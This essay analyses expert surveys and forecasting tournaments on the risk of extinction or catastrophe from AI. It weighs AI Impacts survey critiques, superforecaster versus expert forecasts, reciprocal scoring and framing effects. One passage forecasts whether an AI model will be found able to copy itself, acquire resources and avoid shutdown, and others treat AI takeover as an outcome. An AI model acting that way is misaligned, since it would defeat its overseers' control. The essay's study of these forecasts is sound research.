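Payment gives people with no strong opinions a reason to take part, which should weaken the link between opinion and replying. To measure that link, Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. If the higher offer persuaded many more people to reply and the answers stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the majority who didn't reply think differently. But a higher offer may not attract more people. A member of the survey team said on the forum that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

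Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median on the extinction questions was still 5%. Campaigners and safety specialists therefore cannot explain the median, which is the same without them. People who feel vaguely uneasy about AI may still be somewhat more inclined to answer a survey about its future, and even that mild bias would be enough to move the median.

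### A question that mentions extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the point of view of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that respondents were invited to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen.

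Dietterich is right that researchers disagree about the assumption. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them whether AGI is inevitable, without defining the term, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. However, the assumption does not seem to explain the high figures, since only the long-run question includes it and the direct extinction questions drew higher means. Van Erven's complaint has a similar problem, because the loss-of-control question does briefly name a mechanism and people gave higher answers to it.

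Another worry is that respondents who have never thought about extinction from AI still have to give a number, and may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I don't know". One commenter on the forum guessed that many answers of 5% mean just that, and treated the published median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. Grace replies in the FAQ that a person who thought the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave much higher answers, which are unlikely all to stand for tiny probabilities.

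Her reply addresses the concern that people round up tiny estimates. It is less effective against the possibility that people had no estimate at all, which the survey's own framing effects suggest was common. Controlled tests on other groups have since shown more directly how much wording can change such answers.

Grace concedes that, because the questions also cover disempowerment, it is unclear how much of the probability people gave was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share was small. Several respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind. The headlines about wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what the researchers had asked, and probably beyond what many respondents meant.

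### Machine-learning experts as forecasters

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyse the questions carefully before they answer. The survey does not ask them to justify their predictions, and they took a median of 16 minutes to answer all the questions. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. The commenter who had defended the response rate on the forum considered this lack of prior thought a much bigger problem for interpreting the results than non-response. Mitchell thought the organisers had also missed relevant expertise, because they did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI and ethics.

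In the FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for collecting such numbers even if they are not reliable forecasts. The first is that the survey contradicts the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The second is that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already betting on some view of the future, usually without saying so.

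Her first reason is sound. Respondents' answers are evidence of what researchers think, even if the respondents have no skill at forecasting. About 760 of them gave a probability of 10% or higher in 2024, so it is false that nobody in the field is worried, whatever the people who did not reply believe.

The second reason shows that some guess is necessary, but not that the average guess of machine-learning authors is better than one from economists, professional forecasters or a dedicated study of each risk, which Dietterich would rather fund. It is also unclear whether more thought would lower the figures. In 2023 the median on the extinction questions was 9% among respondents who had thought about the social impacts a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about them little. Those who had thought more may have become better informed, or they may have thought about the subject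 because it already worried them. Grace and colleagues, discussing the long-run question, say they cannot separate the two explanations.

### Funding and effective altruism

Some researchers told Scientific American that AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism may have influenced how the organisers framed the survey questions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the main threats to humanity's survival. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that promotes the movement. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that some in the field resented a focus on extinction at the expense of other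 problems.

Grace told the magazine that she could do little about a complaint that she and her colleagues are effective altruists. She pointed out that she had written a well-regarded essay, which she considers one of the best, against the case that AI will drive humanity extinct, and said that views at AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the FAQ she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to oblige the organisers to produce biased results.

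This is a fair answer to the suspicion that somebody adjusted the results. Grace and colleagues also registered their plan for the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, and published the full questionnaire and anonymised data, so a sceptic can redo the calculations. But funding matters most before any data exist, because people who regard extinction as the central question about AI pay for surveys that ask about it. The resulting numbers can then dominate public discussion without anyone being dishonest. That part of the objection stands, though it concerns which questions get asked and does not show that the answers are too high. Whether such figures serve the companies building AI is a separate question.

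Surveys by other teams, several of which Grace and colleagues describe, are a better test of whether the organisers' views have affected the answers. In the 2019 follow-up by a different team, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, where AI Impacts has always found 5%. In a 2022 survey of authors from computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so non-response is an even greater problem there. In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where AI will end up, and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. The results differ a good deal, but so do the questions, and a sizeable minority has serious worries even in surveys that AI Impacts did not run.

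### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think that asking for a probability of extinction reveals very little about the range of opinion among AI researchers, because respondents have to act as experts who can predict the future and cannot say that something else matters more. In June and July 2024 the team therefore asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

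| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents the result as a corrective to media hype. The title of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not".

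The exact figure depends on how the team drew the categories. The team could have put a fear that AI would escape human control under alignment and control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment. Those four categories and existential risk add up to 12.0%, but their combined share is at most that, because one answer can count in several categories. By comparison, nearly a quarter of answers fell into at least one of four categories about how people use AI. On any reasonable grouping, few researchers named extinction or anything close to it.

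This survey's response rate is not a reason to prefer it either. The team wrote to 99,516 authors with papers on a preprint server and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited, and fewer people answered the open question. They offered no payment, and Grace objects that they do not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. By the method used above for AI Impacts, the share of invited authors who would name existential risk could be anything from about 0.1% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place. They also have a point of view, since they present their results as a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to long-term risks.

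Taken at face value, the two surveys are compatible, because respondents estimated how likely an outcome is in one and named their greatest worry in the other. When answering the open question, or the AI Impacts question about how much concern various scenarios deserve, a researcher can put a nearer or likelier harm first and still give extinction a 10% chance. The open question could not show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, which Karanam's title suggests they are, because each person named only one worry. The AI Impacts figures also do not show that extinction is researchers' greatest worry.

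Still, the two results are informative together. Suppose the two samples held the same views, which is only roughly plausible because O'Donovan and colleagues also invited people who apply AI in other sciences or study it as a social phenomenon. About half of researchers would then give a probability of 10% or more to extinction or something like it, but 3.4% would name it as their main worry. That is at most one in fifteen of those who gave the high probability, or about one in four if all five related categories count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds this kind of pattern hard to accept, because he thinks anyone who really believed in a 10% chance of extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it. He suggests that people may think of today's AI when asked about their concerns, and of machines that surpass humans at everything when asked about extinction. If so, many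 of the probabilities are answers that people give when asked but seldom think about otherwise.

In a small poll in October 2026, the online news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article on a French business technology site. When asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. So at least half of those who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance or more did not choose such systems as the greatest risk of the next ten years.

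Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, a figure of around 40% would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, cautions that the poll does not represent a scientific consensus. The poll also asked about "catastrophe", a looser word than extinction, only weeks after staff at AI companies had issued public warnings, so its result cannot serve as an update to the AI Impacts series.

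## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel that followed

Most people who answer the AI Impacts surveys know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, and they spend only minutes on the questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The Institute's members include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters in earlier tournaments.

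### Participants and questions

The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people at think tanks who studied existential risk in general. They were not a random sample of their fields. A recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited volunteers to apply by answering questions about their views on existential risk, so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to see it and respond.

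*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed their answers in teams, and later exchanged arguments with other teams. The Institute designed the stages to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who led the work, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction, each for several dates and several causes.

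| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Writers usually quote two figures from the tournament, the superforecasters' 0.4% and the AI experts' 3%, which are the medians for extinction caused by AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Institute's announcement of the results, gives the medians for all causes. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI. The AI experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe caused by AI and eight times for extinction.

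Neither question counted disempowerment, so a future in which people survived under the permanent control of machines would not qualify unless a tenth of humanity had died first. The AI Impacts question that had a median of 5% in the same year did count disempowerment. The AI experts' 3% is therefore fairly close to the machine-learning researchers' 5%, given that the experts answered a narrower question with a deadline of 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% is much lower than either.

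All these forecasts predate ChatGPT. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before its release.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. Under one common rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Nobody could apply this rule in 2022 to a question about 2100, because the outcome was not yet known.

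A prize of this kind would give forecasters little incentive to be accurate on such questions even if the answer arrived tomorrow. Someone who believes the probability of an event is p but states q expects an extra penalty of (q − p)². For a person who believes 50% and says 60%, the extra penalty is 0.01. For a person who believes 0.1% and says 1%, it is 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, although the second person has overstated the risk tenfold. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that at such low probabilities the tournament wasn't really based on incentives, and this arithmetic is one reason to agree with him.

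The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding things they could measure immediately, such as how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this reciprocal scoring. Suppose two groups work separately on the same question, and each earns money by predicting the other's median. If each expects the other to study the evidence carefully, its best strategy is to do the same, because that is the most likely way to match the other's median.

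Rewarding participants for predicting others' forecasts only works if they expect those others to get the answer right. If a participant believes that the risk is 20% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%, she earns the most by predicting 0.5%. This encourages her to understand the superforecasters rather than work harder on her own estimate. A widely expected answer can also sustain itself, because if everybody thinks that everybody else will say 1%, predicting 1% earns the most whatever the evidence. The teams also had months of discussion, so participants could learn one another's opinions without working anything out from the evidence.

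In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. They may have been poor judges of opinion outside their own circle, which is some reason to doubt their judgement in general. But people with unusual views who assume that others share them will make this mistake whether or not those views are true.

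### Four months of argument

The Institute had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce better estimates than either group could make alone. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have to multiply the odds of extinction (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by about eight. That would take evidence about eight times likelier if extinction is going to happen than if it isn't. People often change their minds by that much about ordinary questions. A well-informed person's disagreement is also evidence, so two people who fully respected each other's judgement should have moved closer even without hearing a new argument.

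Karger and colleagues think this lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had weighed weak evidence about the future impartially. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely the longer it will be before the outcome could embarrass them. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The two groups also often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

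Some participants and readers had a simpler explanation, that the debate had not been very good. Alexander suspected that many participants were largely new to the arguments about AI, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent progress in AI was mostly hype.

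### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group, and the rest came from a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

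Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for events that might resolve their disagreement.

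The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a world in which AI takes control but keeps a few million people alive and the economy running.

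| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but the arguments seem to have contributed little. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to the recently released GPT-4. One of the six moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, so the lower forecast did not clearly reflect greater optimism. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The group's median rose slightly while its mean fell, so it is hard to say that the sceptics moved in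 either direction. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was still below the lowest in the concerned group.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly and could argue well, so the 20% is not an estimate of what AI experts believe. Such people may also be harder than most to persuade, which limits what their failure to converge shows about debate in general. The same team published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*.

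### What they disagreed about

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason the two sides disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to summarise the other's best arguments, the summaries were close to what the other side had written itself. The two sides also disagreed about more than whether a few survivors in remote places would prevent literal extinction. The median sceptic put the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

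Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for differences of opinion about the near future. Participants proposed events that might happen by 2030, and for 33 of the most promising they gave the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened. The probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen follows from these. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the event,

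P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C)).

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, started with a 22.9% probability of catastrophe, gave the finding a 31.5% chance and would go up to 30.5% if it was made. This implies a fall to (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4% if it was not. A sceptic called Blake would stay at about 0.2% in both cases. Their disagreement would grow to about 30 points with the finding and shrink to about 19 without it. Since both thought the finding less likely than not, they could expect to end up about one point closer.

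That was the median pair for the strongest of the questions, so events before 2030 explain only a small part of the disagreement. This is partly because a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. The median sceptic would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR reported those abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of such a report.

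Participants also considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts, because they did not think those researchers' opinions were evidence about extinction.

The groups were closest on whether AI will become powerful. The median sceptic put a 90% chance on AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The groups differed much more on the year by which AI will have replaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks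 to still need people, and societies to adopt new machines slowly or decide against using them. They also saw no strong reason to think that an advanced AI would have goals that require everyone's death, while the concerned group thought such goals quite likely, if only as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

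| Period | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) On these numbers, much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing. The agreement is of little use as a forecast, since nobody has a track record on thousand-year questions and the sceptics' 30% depends on including outcomes milder than extinction. But it helps explain why several of them objected to being called sceptics, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

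These differences reflected more general habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed in it. The concerned group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Eight weeks of reading and discussion are unlikely to change how a person weighs theory against precedent, and no event before 2030 was likely to show which habit produces better forecasts for 2100.

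### The first check of accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers compared those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
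|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

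The experts gave each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four errors, so the results are far from independent and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A factor of about three in the experts' favour is therefore a fairer summary than the factor of about 65 that four independent results would give.

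Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI results therefore do not show that the experts were better forecasters in general.

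In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

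The organisers also divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the near-term questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the estimates, for AI or for any other danger.

### Whether forecasting skill transfers to extinction

On the tournament questions that allow a comparison, superforecasters had no better record than specialists. This removes much of the reason to defer to superforecasters on this subject, since the usual argument for preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3% is that they have a better record. It is not a reason to defer to the experts, who had no better record overall.

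The lack of correlation is fairly weak evidence against a link between forecasting skill and sound judgement about AI risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. Such questions barely separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If participants differed little in measured accuracy, a real link could exist without showing up in these data.

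There were also too few questions to test forecasters on the low probabilities at issue. If all 38 had concerned events with a true probability of 3%, about one event would have happened on average. At 0.38%, the average would have been 0.14. In either case, it would be unsurprising if none happened. A forecaster can therefore have a good record without having shown an ability to tell a 1 in 250 risk from a 1 in 30 risk.

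Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts longer than a year or two. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts, on some kinds of political question, were still more accurate after 25 years than simple extrapolation from past rates, though much less accurate than over the first two years. By comparison, the questions in the competition that best documents superforecasters' abilities were open for an average of 214 days. But slow political changes have many precedents, unlike human extinction.

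The habit of expecting little change is probably the main thing that superforecasters carry over from their other work. It earns good scores because most dramatic predictions are wrong, so a long record of success is weak evidence that they can predict the rare case in which the world changes abruptly. The habit also led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. How much this should count against their extinction estimate depends on the reasons behind it. A sceptic who thinks that dangerous AI cannot arrive before 2100 should be less sure after seeing progress outrun the forecasts. But an AI's Olympiad medal is hardly relevant to someone who expects powerful AI and thinks that killing all humans would be very hard even for a machine with every intellectual advantage.

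More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose surveys came before the AI Impacts series, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such an outcome would be a sharper test than most of the first 38 questions, but it too would test forecasts about progress rather than extinction. Critics who reject extinction forecasts altogether think that no number of near-term results can validate them.

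### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament was a single exercise, so it could not show how opinions change. The Institute has since set up a standing panel for that purpose, which it surveys every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has more than 300 computer scientists, economists and other experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public.

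An early question asked panellists to predict what other panellists would conclude, a task related to reciprocal scoring. Readers of the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out an error in how the Institute had handled the answers, and the Institute corrected the post and the report. A prediction that 30% of a panel will hold a view is easy to confuse with a 30% probability that the view is true, because both are percentages.

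The ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, almost the same threshold as the tournament's. Panellists answered assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

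| Median expert forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the estimated probability fivefold for both 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

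All these figures are conditional on a scenario. An expert who considered the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would arrive at about 6% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without any assumption about progress. The lower figure may not mean that experts have become less worried, because the panel includes economists and others who were not in the earlier group. But the results show no sign that worry has increased, even though AI had by then advanced much faster than the tournament's participants had expected.

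The Institute's summary of the round gave only the experts' figures for this catastrophe and included no forecast of extinction. It did report all three groups' medians for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic about this, at 70%, followed by experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Panellists named accidents in power grids and military systems, along with cyberattacks, as the likeliest sources of such an event. These have close precedents, so superforecasters can apply their usual methods to them. Their low 2022 figure for extinction therefore probably did not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

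## Experiments in changing the question

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates on the same risks. Their median probability was 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts. When the researchers asked the same sample again in a different way, the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

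### Reference odds

In the follow-up survey, respondents saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Median probability by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for 1-in-X, after seeing examples |
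|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, the different wordings in the AI Impacts surveys changed the median by a factor of two.

However, the median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both surveys, at 40% in the first and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the danger, but almost no idea how large the danger is.

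The Institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that several respondents chose the lowest probability on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been using the lowest number available to indicate that the risk is very low. If so, the 1 in 30 million figure mainly reflects the examples the researchers picked.

People can use percentages in the same loose way. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, giving her probability of human extinction from AI on a New York Times podcast. In his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested about 15%, which was three times the median among AI researchers at the time.

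### Format or examples

The follow-up survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which change lowered the answers. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. One pointed out that people usually see odds used for rare events, such as lottery wins, and percentages for events such as elections, where both outcomes are plausible. To this reader, 0.1% felt low and 1 in 1,000 felt high, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write very different numbers in the two formats.

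Another reader suspected that the examples had caused the low answers, and proposed a test. One group would see the same rare events with their probabilities as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be responsible for them.

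Research on how people read probabilities suggests that the format contributed to the effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, and 1 in 20 as less risky than 5 in 100. If odds make the same risk look larger, a person needs longer odds to express a slight worry. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes conflicting experiments on whether people understand a weather forecast better as a probability or as a frequency. In one series, the format mattered much less than whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make. None of this research suggests that format alone could change an answer 600,000-fold, so the examples probably accounted for most of the difference.

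Karger showed in an interview how an example can change an answer. He asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed lower than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people because of allergies, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The figure from the data is roughly 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was at least 20 times too low and her second was close.

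In that case the reference odds raised the answer, and in the extinction survey they lowered it, but both times the answer moved towards the example. Rodriguez also had a reason to change her answer, because she knew something about both causes of death and could compare them. A newborn's chance of becoming president provides no such information about AI.

There is also some reason to think that 1 in 30 million is too low. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff 2023) collects precedents and analogies for the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Its starting probabilities for human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the precedents are combined and interpreted. The public's 2% falls within that range, while 1 in 30 million is 3,000 times lower than its lower end. The range is too wide to give the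 2% much support, but a person who answers 1 in 30 million needs some reason to be so much more confident of survival than these precedents suggest.

### Whether experts would move too

The effect matters most if it extends to the experts whose figures people quote. An employee of the Institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants than among the public. Most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

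A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking in odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. These reductions are invented. Nobody knew the real ones, because the Institute had not tried reference odds on either group by September 2024, when Karger gave his interview.

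Training in probability does not seem to fully prevent errors in judging it. In 1948, Preston and Baratta found that both students and university faculty in mathematics, statistics and psychology overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. AI experts also give very different numbers when the format allows it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows a survey in which their answers for the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Some of that range must reflect real disagreement, but it is hard to believe anyone can tell a 1 in 100 billion chance from a 1 in 10 billion chance.

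### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

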